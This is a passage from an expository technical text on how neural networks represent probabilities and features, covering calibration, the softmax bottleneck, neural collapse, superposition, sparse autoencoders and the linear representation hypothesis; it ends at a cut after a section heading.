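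The match was almost exact, with a distance of at most 0.0056, for 20% of the contexts. Most of these were fixed phrases and stretches of computer code that nearly always continue the same way. Many of the worst mismatches involved contexts that occurred once or twice. For example, "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" occurs once, so the observed frequencies put all the probability on one continuation, while the 12-billion-weight model spread it over many. In this case the model is surely closer to the true distribution than the observed frequencies are, so the large distance is not a failure of the model.

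Other mismatches are harder to excuse. A code fragment that declares a private text variable occurs 14,151 times and is followed by many different names, yet the distance was 0.79, with the model's distribution even more spread out than the observed one. Among contexts with at least 10,000 occurrences, the distance rose strongly with the entropy of the observed frequencies (a rank correlation of 0.81 for the largest model). The models thus did worst where the next token is truly uncertain, which is where the difference between a probability and a best guess matters most. The distance was smaller for longer contexts.

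Chance variation between training runs explains only part of the gap. When Izzo compared models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data, the larger ones agreed with each other more closely than with the data. The Pythia models are small by current standards, and the two largest had incorrectly set initial weights, so their exact figures may not hold for other models.

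### A flat boundary as a ratio of probabilities

The probabilistic view also gives a meaning to the geometry of the last layer. Take two equally common classes whose members lie along a line, each in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with a variance of 1. One class centres on −1 and the other on +1. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a point x belongs to the right-hand class equal the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities:

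−(x − 1)²/2 + (x + 1)²/2 = 2x

The squared terms cancel, leaving a linear function. Applying a sigmoid to the logit 2x therefore gives exactly the right probability: 0.5 at x = 0, 0.73 at x = 0.5 and 0.88 at x = 1. In more dimensions, two Gaussian clouds of the same shape give log-odds of the form w·x + b, and the boundary where both classes are equally likely is flat. If the clouds have different shapes, the squared terms no longer cancel and the boundary is curved.

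The last layer of any softmax classifier has this linear form. If h is the last activation vector, the log-odds between answers i and j are

(wᵢ − wⱼ)·h + bᵢ − bⱼ

A flat boundary in this space is a set of points where two answers are equally probable. Moving a fixed distance directly away from it multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. The earlier layers have to map the inputs to points where this rule gives the right odds, so the classes need not be Gaussian or have flat boundaries in the original input space.

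### Neural collapse

In image classifiers, long training often produces an extreme version of this arrangement. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of network on seven image collections and continued well after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. The activation vectors for each class converged towards a single point, the class mean. The class means became equally distant from their common centre, with the same angle between every pair. The weight vector for each class lined up with its class mean, and the network came to assign each image to the class with the nearest mean.

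The angle between the class means is the largest that all pairs can share. If C vectors of length 1 all have the same cosine c between them, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)c. A squared length cannot be negative, so c is at least −1/(C − 1). The means of three classes point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, 120° apart, and the means of four classes point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The angle is about 96° for ten classes and barely more than 90° for the thousand classes of ImageNet.

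The weights align with the class means, as the Gaussian example suggests they should. When all classes have the same variance s² in every direction, the correct weights are proportional to the class means divided by s², so the correct log-odds grow as s² shrinks. In the one-dimensional example, they are 2x when the variance is 1 and 20x when it is 0.1. A network whose training images have collapsed almost to points can therefore give nearly 100% probability to the right class for each one, which it must do to drive the cross-entropy towards zero.

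*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the activations for test images did not collapse in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. In several settings, more collapse on the training set was associated with worse performance on test images or new tasks. Papyan and colleagues had instead found that accuracy and robustness improved as collapse progressed, so collapse alone is a poor indicator of how a network will perform on new images. A survey, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), adds that collapse depends on the size of the network, the error function and the course of optimisation.

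Language models cannot reach this arrangement for their whole vocabulary, because C equally spaced class means need at least C − 1 dimensions. A language model may have a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and only 4,000 dimensions in its last layer. Most contexts also have no single right continuation, so their representations have no single class mean to collapse onto.

### The softmax bottleneck

The shortage of dimensions also limits which distributions a language model can output. The model computes each token's logit as the dot product w·h, where w is that token's output vector and h is the last activation vector. If h has D entries and the vocabulary has V tokens, the lists of logits for all contexts lie in a D-dimensional subspace of a V-dimensional space. Yang and colleagues showed in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) that if the true log-probabilities over all contexts span more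 than D + 1 dimensions, the model must output the wrong distribution for at least one context, whatever its other layers compute.

The words *king*, *queen*, *man* and *woman* give a concrete case, which *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) mentions as a simple example. Suppose that their output vectors form a parallelogram, so that king + woman = queen + man. Then the logits satisfy the same equation for every h, and so

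p(king) · p(woman) = p(queen) · p(man)

If the output vectors for *king*, *woman*, *queen* and *man* form an exact parallelogram, no context can give *king* and *woman* probabilities of 49% each and *queen* and *man* 1% each. The product of each pair's probabilities must be equal, but here the products would be 0.24 and 0.0001. The same identity prevents a single affine function from computing exclusive-or. Real output vectors form only rough parallelograms, so the restriction holds only approximately in practice.

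The limit is much weaker for the most likely token, so the bottleneck mainly distorts the probabilities of less likely ones. Godey and Artzi prove that, for a vocabulary of any size, two dimensions are enough to approximate the top token's correct probability in every context as closely as desired. If the output vectors lie at different points on a circle and h points at one of them, that vector's token has the highest logit. As the length of h grows from zero, the token's probability rises smoothly from 1/V towards 1, so some length gives the required value. Godey and Artzi also cite a 2026 result by Basri and Jacobs that covers more than the top token.

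Izzo tested whether the bottleneck explains the gap between the Pythia models and their data. He limited the logits to 2,560 dimensions, the width of the 2.8-billion-weight model, and fitted them as closely as possible to the observed frequencies for his 84,000 contexts. They fit far better than any of the models did, including the largest. At least for these contexts, the last layer could represent better probabilities than the models produce. But a full training run involves about 300 billion predictions, and the same width might not be enough for all of them.

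Width may matter more for learning than for what a finished model can represent. During training, the correction to the V logits passes back through the last layer, which compresses it into D numbers. Godey and Artzi found that 95–99% of the correction's length disappears in this step in five families of language models. This compression is less harmful than the figure suggests, because the lost part consists of changes to the logits that no change in h could produce. The remaining D numbers are still the exact slope of the error with respect to h.

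Godey and Artzi's training experiments are better evidence of harm. They trained eight models with the same 4,096-dimensional transformer but limited the last step to between 32 and 4,096 dimensions. The widest model needed only 700 million tokens to reach the error that the narrowest reached after 11 billion. A narrow last step also restricts the possible outputs, so this comparison mixes the two problems. To separate them, Godey and Artzi used an artificial language in which every text repeats one randomly chosen symbol. Two dimensions are enough to represent this language. A model with 576 dimensions learned it well when the vocabulary was small, but with 131,072 symbols it failed at every learning rate they tried.

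Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities* (2019) adds a nonlinear step to the output layer, which enlarges the set of distributions the network can produce. According to Godey and Artzi, such designs still send the correction back through D numbers. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) adds a second route for predictions and corrections, which is less affected by either problem.

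### Measuring calibration

Researchers rarely know the true probability of an answer for a particular photograph or question. They can check something weaker: whether answers with a stated probability of 80% turn out to be right 80% of the time. A network that passes this check at every level is *calibrated*. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

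ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose a network answers 60 questions with 90% confidence and gets 48 right (80%), and answers 40 with 60% confidence and gets 26 right (65%). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 5 points. Weighting each gap by its share of the 100 questions gives an ECE of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points.

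A network can have a low ECE without detecting any pattern. For example, a digit classifier that gives every digit a probability of 10% has an ECE of zero on a balanced test set. Errors can also cancel within a bin. Many studies therefore also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), which also improves when a network gives higher probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones.

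The best-known result for image classifiers comes from Guo and colleagues, who found in 2017 that the networks of the time were often overconfident. They recommended *temperature scaling*, which divides all logits by one number, T, chosen using separate data. With T = 2, the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 become 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186, and the order of the answers stays the same.

The degree of overconfidence varies with the difficulty of the task. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) reports the test error and average confidence of four classifiers. On handwritten digits, confidence was 99.1% and accuracy was 99.5%. The figures were 98.0% and 96.5% on photographs of house numbers, 94.9% and 91.1% on CIFAR-10, and 75.1% and 68.0% on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The ECE of the top answers is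 at least as large as the gap between these averages, so it was at least 7 points on CIFAR-100. These networks were already trained with a penalty on large weights, which tends to reduce overconfidence.

### Language models before and after tuning

Language models that have only been pretrained to predict text are often well calibrated. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation that does not require training to reach a perfect minimum. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Lowering its confidence to 60% in those cases would reduce its cross-entropy, from 0.696 to 0.673 in a simple two-answer setting. Training should find an improvement this easy. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this type would help. They assume that pretraining finds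 all the easy adjustments, which they have only partially proved.

Nakkiran and colleagues used this explanation to predict when models would be calibrated on whole answers, which may take many tokens and many forms. Since "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing, they sampled several answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They expected good calibration only where a model could easily learn to predict, before writing its first word, which group its answer would fall into. Across four sets of questions and models with 0.5 to 70 billion weights, pretrained models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they wrote out their reasoning first. This fits the prediction, since a model that needs several steps to reach an answer cannot easily predict it beforehand.

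Training a pretrained model to be an assistant usually makes its calibration worse. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six open-weight models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They tested each model before and after tuning, and then with the chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking. They calculated expected calibration error (ECE) from the probabilities of all four options, not only the chosen one.

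| Model | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, tuned with template | ECE, pretrained | ECE, tuned | ECE, tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
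| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

All six models became more accurate and less well calibrated. The average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 6 points to 22, and tuning accounted for most of the rise. The larger model in each family had the smaller error after tuning. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures may differ for newer ones.

The chat template matters partly because of where it places the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed tuned models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely it was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher, depending on how they asked, when the answer appeared as the model's own reply than when it appeared in the user's message. Moving it to the user's message also reduced the calibration error. The models' probabilities therefore depend on who seems to have given the answer,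 so they are not simply estimates of whether it is true.

Reinforcement learning, a common part of tuning, can make a model overconfident. Suppose that one answer has a 70% chance of being right and another has 30%, and that the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. A model that gives the first answer 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time gets an average reward of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A model that always gives the first answer gets 0.7. The reward therefore pushes the output probability of the best guess towards 100%, whereas cross-entropy would hold it at 70%. After such training, the softmax output is closer to a policy for choosing words than to a forecast. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), citing Kalai and colleagues, notes that most benchmarks similarly favour guessing. They score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so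 any guess that might be right has a higher expected score.

Tuning on example answers can have the same effect, even though it uses cross-entropy. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that models were overconfident on MMLU after such tuning, whichever set of examples the developers used. Cross-entropy favours calibration on the training text, which may differ a great deal from the test questions. Label smoothing, which lowers the target for the correct token from 100% to about 90% and divides the rest among the other tokens, reduced the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy.

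Tuning that harms a model's calibration on one measure may not harm it on another. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares the unpredictability of the text a model generates with the model's average error on human text. On this measure, tuning seemed to improve Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 models but made Llama 3 models worse, which the paper tentatively attributes to a misconfigured tokenizer. The evidence that tuning harms calibration is therefore strongest for the probabilities models give to answers.

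### Confidence far from the data

Good calibration on a test set does not show that a network will be well calibrated on inputs unlike any in that set. For example, suppose the exclusive-or network's probability of "yes" is σ(f − 0.5). At (1, 1), f = 0 and the probability is 0.38, so the network is only 62% confident in the correct answer, "no". At (10, 10), far from all four inputs that the rule covers, f = 10 + 10 − 2·19 = −18. The probability of "yes" is then about 10⁻⁸, so the network is almost certain of "no".

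Hein and colleagues proved that nearly every ReLU classifier behaves like this. Start from an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, so that it moves outwards along a straight line. The line can meet only finitely many regions. Because activation regions are convex, the line cannot leave one and come back to it, so it must eventually stay in a single region for good. There the logits are affine functions of the input, and the difference between any two has the form

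α(vᵢ − vⱼ)·x + constant

Unless two classes have identical slopes, one logit outgrows all the others as the input moves outward in almost every direction. Softmax then gives that class a probability that approaches 1. Temperature scaling does not prevent this, because dividing the logits by T only means that the input must move further out to reach the same probability.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded, so Hein and colleagues also ran an experiment. They multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The typical factor was 1.5 for the digit classifier and 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 classifier. When they cut the scaled pixels back to the permitted range, the four classifiers were still more than 95% confident in at least 98.7% of cases.

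They then trained the networks to give equal probabilities to noise images, including images altered to provoke high confidence. The share of confident answers in the same test fell to zero for digits and CIFAR-100 and to 3.4% for CIFAR-10, but stayed at 50.2% for house numbers. A different architecture can remove the problem. If each logit is a sum of Gaussian bumps centred on the training inputs, all logits approach zero far from those inputs, so softmax gives every class nearly the same probability. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds a class whose probability dominates far from the data.

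### Distributions over outputs and over inputs

High confidence far from the data can be correct. In the example of two Gaussian classes, the log-odds at x = 10 are 20, so the right-hand class has a probability of 0.999999998, which is correct given that one of the two classes produced the point. The point is still extremely unusual, because the density of the two classes together is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ there, compared with 0.23 at x = 1.

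A classifier's softmax gives p(y|x), the probability of each output given the input. How common the input itself is depends on a different distribution, p(x). Training with cross-entropy on labels fits only p(y|x). A digit classifier shown a photograph of a shoe must still give the ten digits probabilities that sum to 100%, and nothing in its training requires those probabilities to be equal.

Language models blur this distinction, because each token is first an output and then part of the next input. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives a probability for a whole text:

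p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂|x₁) · … · p(xₙ|x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A language model therefore does have a distribution over texts, and can give a strange one a very low probability. But these probabilities don't reliably identify unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues cite studies in which models of image distributions gave high densities to images outside the classes they were meant to model.

### What the probabilities leave unexplained

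Even perfect calibration would not show what a network detects. The cow classifier responds to grass, but a probability of 95% for "cow" could still be well calibrated on photographs like those it was trained on. The same probability would be badly wrong for photographs of empty meadows.

Networks can also produce similar outputs in different ways. Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, trained small networks to compute the exclusive-or of two angles. Each angle counted as 1 in one half of the circle and 0 in the other. They measured how much each layer stretched or compressed the space of inputs. A network with two hidden layers first separated the halves of each circle by stretching the space near the dividing points, then applied the exclusive-or. A network with one hidden layer performed about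 as well but mixed the two steps.

The output probabilities do not even fix the arrangement of the last activation space. If W is the matrix of output weights and A is any invertible matrix, then

Wh = (WA⁻¹)(Ah)

Replacing the activation vector h by Ah and the output weight matrix W by WA⁻¹, where A is any invertible matrix, can change the lengths of the activation vectors and the angles between them, but it does not change the logits or probabilities. Two networks with identical outputs can therefore differ considerably in the directions they use to represent grass and cows.

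## The view that patterns are directions

Replacing h by Ah changes angles and lengths but keeps straight lines straight. If adding a vector v to h makes a language model's output more French, adding Av has the same effect in the altered network. Many researchers believe that networks store patterns as directions in activation space, with one direction for each property of the input and the distance along it giving the property's strength. They call these properties *features* and the claim the *linear representation hypothesis*. On this view, a network detects grass when its activation vector has a large component in the grass direction, even if no single unit responds only to grass. The evidence is good for many individual features, but much weaker for the claim that directions account for everything a network computes.

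### From word arithmetic to a hypothesis

The idea became well known through word embeddings, which give each word a vector. Mikolov and colleagues found in 2013 that taking the vector for *king*, subtracting *man* and adding *woman* gives a vector close to *queen*. The step from *man* to *woman* is roughly the same as the step from *king* to *queen*, so gender seems to have a direction. Such arithmetic does not always work. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one.

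Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the hypothesis its current form. They assume that activations break down into features that people can understand one at a time, and that each feature has a direction. If feature i has strength zᵢ and vector aᵢ, the activation vector is

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

The features can still be complicated functions of the input. A network may need many layers to compute whether a photograph contains a dog. Only the step from the features' strengths to the activation vector has to be linear.

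Elhage and colleagues expect networks to represent features as directions because units compute weighted sums. Networks don't have to use this format, but it lets a unit in the next layer pick out a feature in one step, whereas other formats would generally take several layers to decode.

Features are hard to define. "Toy Models of Superposition" provisionally defines them as properties of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a unit, and acknowledges that this definition is slightly circular. Counting every function of the input as a feature would admit arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car", while a definition limited to properties that people understand would exclude, for example, an unknown chemical pattern that helps a network predict how proteins fold.

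### Directions at the output layer

"Linear" has had at least three meanings in this research. It can mean that the differences between paired words, such as *man* and *woman* or *king* and *queen*, all point the same way. It can also mean that a linear probe can read a concept, or that adding a vector changes a concept in the output. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proved that the three are connected at a language model's last layer.

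A hypothetical last layer with two dimensions shows the connection between reading and steering. Suppose that each female word's output vector equals its male counterpart's plus (1, 0), and each French word's equals its English counterpart's plus (1, 1). Logits are dot products, so adding v to the activation vector raises the log-odds of a female word over its male counterpart by v·(1, 0), and those of a French word over its English counterpart by v·(1, 1). Adding (1, 0) raises both by 1, so French words also become more likely. Adding (1, −1) raises the log-odds for female words by 1 and leaves those for French words unchanged. The vector for reading gender is therefore (1, 0), but the vector for steering gender alone is (1, −1).

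Park and colleagues reconcile the two by changing how they measure angles. Gender and language are *causally separable*, which means that either can change without the other. Their *causal inner product* is a substitute for the dot product that makes separable concepts perpendicular. In the example, it is uᵀMv, where M is the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The product of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is then zero, and M turns the reading vector (1, 0) into the steering vector (1, −1). For a real model, Park and colleagues estimate M from the output vectors γ of the whole vocabulary:

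⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

Using this product amounts to *whitening*, which stretches and squeezes the space until the vocabulary's output vectors spread equally in all directions.

Lee and colleagues found that, in the language model LLaMA-2, the vector differences between paired words were more nearly parallel when the pairs differed in the same concept than when the pairs were random. This held for gender, translation, plurals, and countries with their capitals, but not for parts and wholes. The failure makes the successes more informative because it shows that the test does not find a direction for every relation.

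The proof covers only the last layer, because it relies on the softmax. It also requires pairs of single words that differ in the concept, and no such pair exists for sycophancy or truthfulness. Experiments, however, tend to find the clearest directions in the middle layers. In a 28-layer model, for example, Agarwal and colleagues found that probes and steering for refusal, sycophancy and four other behaviours worked best at layer 15. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch between theory and experiment as an open problem.

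Some geometric claims, such as claims about the angle between the gender and language directions, also depend on the choice of coordinates. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) therefore treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses, each with a different rule for which representations count as the same.

### Three features in two dimensions

The formula for h describes how a network stores features, but later layers must also be able to read them. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish storing features from reading them. *Linear representation* means that h is a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by its feature's strength zᵢ. *Linear accessibility* means that every feature also has a probe vector bᵢ for which bᵢ·h is close to zᵢ. When a layer has more features than dimensions, an arrangement called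 *superposition*, features can be linearly represented without all being linearly accessible.

Take three features in a plane, with vectors of length 1 at 120° to one another:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1, and we read it by taking the dot product of h with the feature's own vector.

| Active features | h | Readings | Readings after ReLU |
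|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the other two readings are negative instead of zero, and ReLU sets them to zero. When two are active, each halves the other's reading. When all three are active, they cancel completely, so the result is the same as when none is active.

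The arrangement therefore works only if features are rare. If each is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, exactly one is active for 13.5% of inputs and two or more for 0.7%. If each is active half the time, the figures are 37.5% and 50%. The alternative is to give two features perpendicular axes and always guess the average value for the third. The triangle has a lower average squared error than this when each feature is active less than a third of the time.

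### Superposition in trained networks

Elhage and colleagues tested whether gradient descent finds such arrangements. Their network compresses a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is one feature's vector. In the training data, each feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The error was Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

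With five features of differing importance and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how rare they were. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones as perpendicular vectors and dropped the other three. When they were zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90%, it stored all five, with their vectors pointing to the corners of a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

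The ReLU makes the difference because of how it treats overlap. When only feature i is active, at full strength, it adds the following error to the reading of feature j:

Iⱼ · ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

Without the ReLU, any overlap between the two vectors causes error. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so vectors more than 90° apart do not interfere when only one feature is active at a time. Neighbouring vectors in the pentagon are only 72° apart and overlap by about 0.31, but a slightly negative bias can cancel a small positive overlap.

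The changes between arrangements were abrupt. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and calculated what share of a dimension each feature had:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. For the triangle, this gives 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. The features clustered at a few values, including 3/4 (a tetrahedron), 2/3, 1/2 (an opposite pair) and 2/5 (a pentagon). When the researchers made some features occur together, the network tended to give them perpendicular vectors or, if there were too few dimensions for that, neighbouring ones. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite vectors.

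If language models do the same, this would explain their polysemantic units. But the experiments used data built from separate, rare features, and the existence of such features in real networks is part of the hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat shapes were at least partly peculiar to their small networks, and said it was very unclear which results would generalise.

### How many features fit

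The middle row of the table shows why the number of features depends on how a network reads them. The vector (0.5, 0.87) could come from features 1 and 2 at strength 1, or from the same two at strength 2 with feature 3 at strength 1. If strengths cannot be negative, the first combination has the smallest total strength. A procedure that minimizes the total would therefore recover the strengths 1, 1 and 0 exactly, whereas the dot products give only half the strength of each active feature.

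Mathematicians developed this kind of search under the name *compressed sensing*. Suppose that a layer stores m features, of which at most k are active at once. Classical results from 2006 show that about

k · log(m/k)

dimensions, times a constant, are enough for exact recovery. But the search is not linear. Garg and colleagues proved that if every feature must have a linear probe with a small error, about k²·log m dimensions are enough, and at least about

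(k² / log k) · log(m/k)

are necessary. Take a million features and ignore the constants. When the number of active features rises from 10 to 100, the requirement for the search grows eightfold, from 115 to 921. The number of dimensions that suffices for linear reading grows a hundredfold, from about 1,400 to 138,000.

Random vectors explain the k². In d dimensions, the overlap between two random vectors of length 1 is typically about 1/√d. With about (log m)/μ² dimensions, all the overlaps among m vectors can stay below μ. Then k active features can distort a reading by up to kμ. Setting μ = ε/k keeps this distortion within ε and requires about (k² log m)/ε² dimensions. The lower bound is harder to prove because the proof must rule out every possible choice of feature and probe vectors.

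For a fixed k, the number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so linear reading still allows a lot of superposition. Adding a bias and a ReLU to each probe does not change the lower bound for on-off features. ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so it cannot separate active and inactive cases whose values already overlapped. The bounds assume the worst combination of active features. In a typical combination, positive and negative interference partly cancel, so a network that can tolerate occasional errors may need fewer dimensions.

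Garg and colleagues also showed that the vector that stores a feature can differ from the vector that reads it. A probe for cats must be nearly perpendicular to the vectors that store *other* features, but it need not point the same way as the vector that stores cats. In the gender example, (1, −1) writes gender and (1, 0) reads it. In an extreme construction, all the storage vectors point almost the same way, and each is nearly perpendicular to its own probe. This requires long vectors. If all vectors have a length close to 1, each storage vector must point in nearly the same direction as its probe. So in real networks, a good probe for a feature is not necessarily a good steering vector for it.

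### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer stores features in superposition, researchers need a way to find the feature vectors without knowing the features in advance. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rebuilds activation vectors from a large dictionary of directions. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, write the standard version, apart from one centring term, as

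a = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The input x is an activation vector from the network under study, and a usually has many more entries than x. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second adds up the entries of a, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms. The Top-K variant drops the second term and keeps only the k largest entries. Each row of W_enc works as a probe vector and each column of W_dec as a storage vector, so a dictionary entry can have two different directions. The penalty can also cause features that often occur together to be merged into one entry, so the entries are not necessarily the network's own features.

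To find out what an entry stands for, researchers look at the inputs that activate it. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a concept as a set of inputs, since a direction alone does not determine where the concept begins. An entry's threshold does, but like any ReLU unit, the entry is active only on one side of a flat boundary. No single entry can isolate the inputs for which exclusive-or gives 1. Two entries can if both must be active, one where x₁ + x₂ is above 0.5 and the other where it is below 1.5. But if one concept forms a ring around another, no finite number of entries combined this way can isolate the ring.

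Early results encouraged researchers to apply the method to larger models. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) used dictionary learning to decompose a small language model. Huben and colleagues found entries in a Pythia model with 70 million weights that people could interpret, such as one for words beginning with "w". In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries with up to 34 million entries on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. Lee and colleagues list entries from that work for the Golden Gate Bridge, functions that add numbers in computer code, security vulnerabilities, sycophancy and deception. When Anthropic's researchers amplified the bridge entry, the model's answers shifted towards the bridge.

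Later work uses such entries to explain particular behaviours. In a 2025 study cited by Garg and colleagues, Lindsey and colleagues traced how one feature leads to another when a model writes a poem or answers a simple question. These explanations apply to one text at a time. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes a central obstacle to extending them to a whole model. In superposition, unrelated features can appear connected only because their vectors overlap. In the triangle, every pair of features has a connection of −0.5, although the features are unrelated.

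### What steering establishes

Steering is the most direct test of whether a direction matters to the output. Turner and colleagues added vectors to the activations of several language models to make their text more positive or less toxic. Kim and colleagues used the same method to make text more liberal or conservative. The evidence for the Golden Gate Bridge entry covers both input and output, since the entry is active on texts about the bridge and raising it makes the model write about the bridge.

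These successes show that many features have usable directions, but not that a network needs a direction for everything it has learned. Merullo and colleagues tested whether a single affine function could turn a model's activation vector for a subject into its vector for a related object, such as France into Paris. This worked for relations whose subjects and objects often occurred together in the training data, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer ones, such as companies and their chief executives. Hernandez and colleagues had earlier found a similar split, even though the models had learned both kinds of fact well, so the models must retrieve some facts in a more complex way. Lee and colleagues caution that the link with how often subjects and objects occur together is so far only a correlation.

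### Categories as corners

Many concepts have no natural opposite. *King* pairs with *queen*, but nothing pairs with "animal" in the same way. Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to such concepts by giving each a vector with a definite length. If ℓ stands for a concept's vector under the causal inner product, the theory predicts that

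ℓ(animal) · (ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal)) = 0

Narrowing "animal" down to "mammal" should add a direction perpendicular to the one for "animal". The categories at one level should form a *simplex*, the general name for a triangle, a tetrahedron and their equivalents in higher dimensions. Park and colleagues reported this geometry for 957 concepts in the language model Gemma, using categories from WordNet, a database that records, for example, that a mammal is a kind of animal.

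In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same code on categories that should not have this structure. Random groups of unrelated words also formed simplices and had perpendicular vectors. The vectors for joy and sadness were perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Replacing the model's output vectors with random, untrained ones gave the same geometry for the animal categories.

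Part of the explanation is whitening, which makes the vocabulary's vectors as nearly perpendicular as it can. If it made the vectors for the letters a to f exactly perpendicular, with length 1, an invented category "blegg" containing a, b and c could be represented by their average, (a + b + c)/3. The dot products of "blegg" with a and with itself would both be 1/3, so the vector from "blegg" to a would be perpendicular to "blegg", as the theory predicts for a real hierarchy. Language models usually have more tokens than dimensions, so whitening cannot make all the vectors exactly perpendicular. But in the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma's vectors, even random vectors are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. Simplices are equally easy to get, since any four points not in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron.

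The critique removes most of the support that these shapes gave to the hypothesis, so any new report of them needs a comparison with random categories. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes triangles of three related languages and tetrahedra of four in Mistral, Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. The shapes alone prove little, but the study also found that distances reflected how similar the languages were, which random vectors would not explain. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes the geometry of hierarchies to patterns in the training text. Such patterns could also explain whatever structure remains after the comparison with random categories.

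Training can also produce simplices for a reason unrelated to hierarchies. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) cites work by Zhao and colleagues that extends neural collapse from image classifiers to next-token prediction. The earlier evidence from word pairs is stronger than the evidence from categories because it included random pairs as a comparison.

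### Some features or all of them

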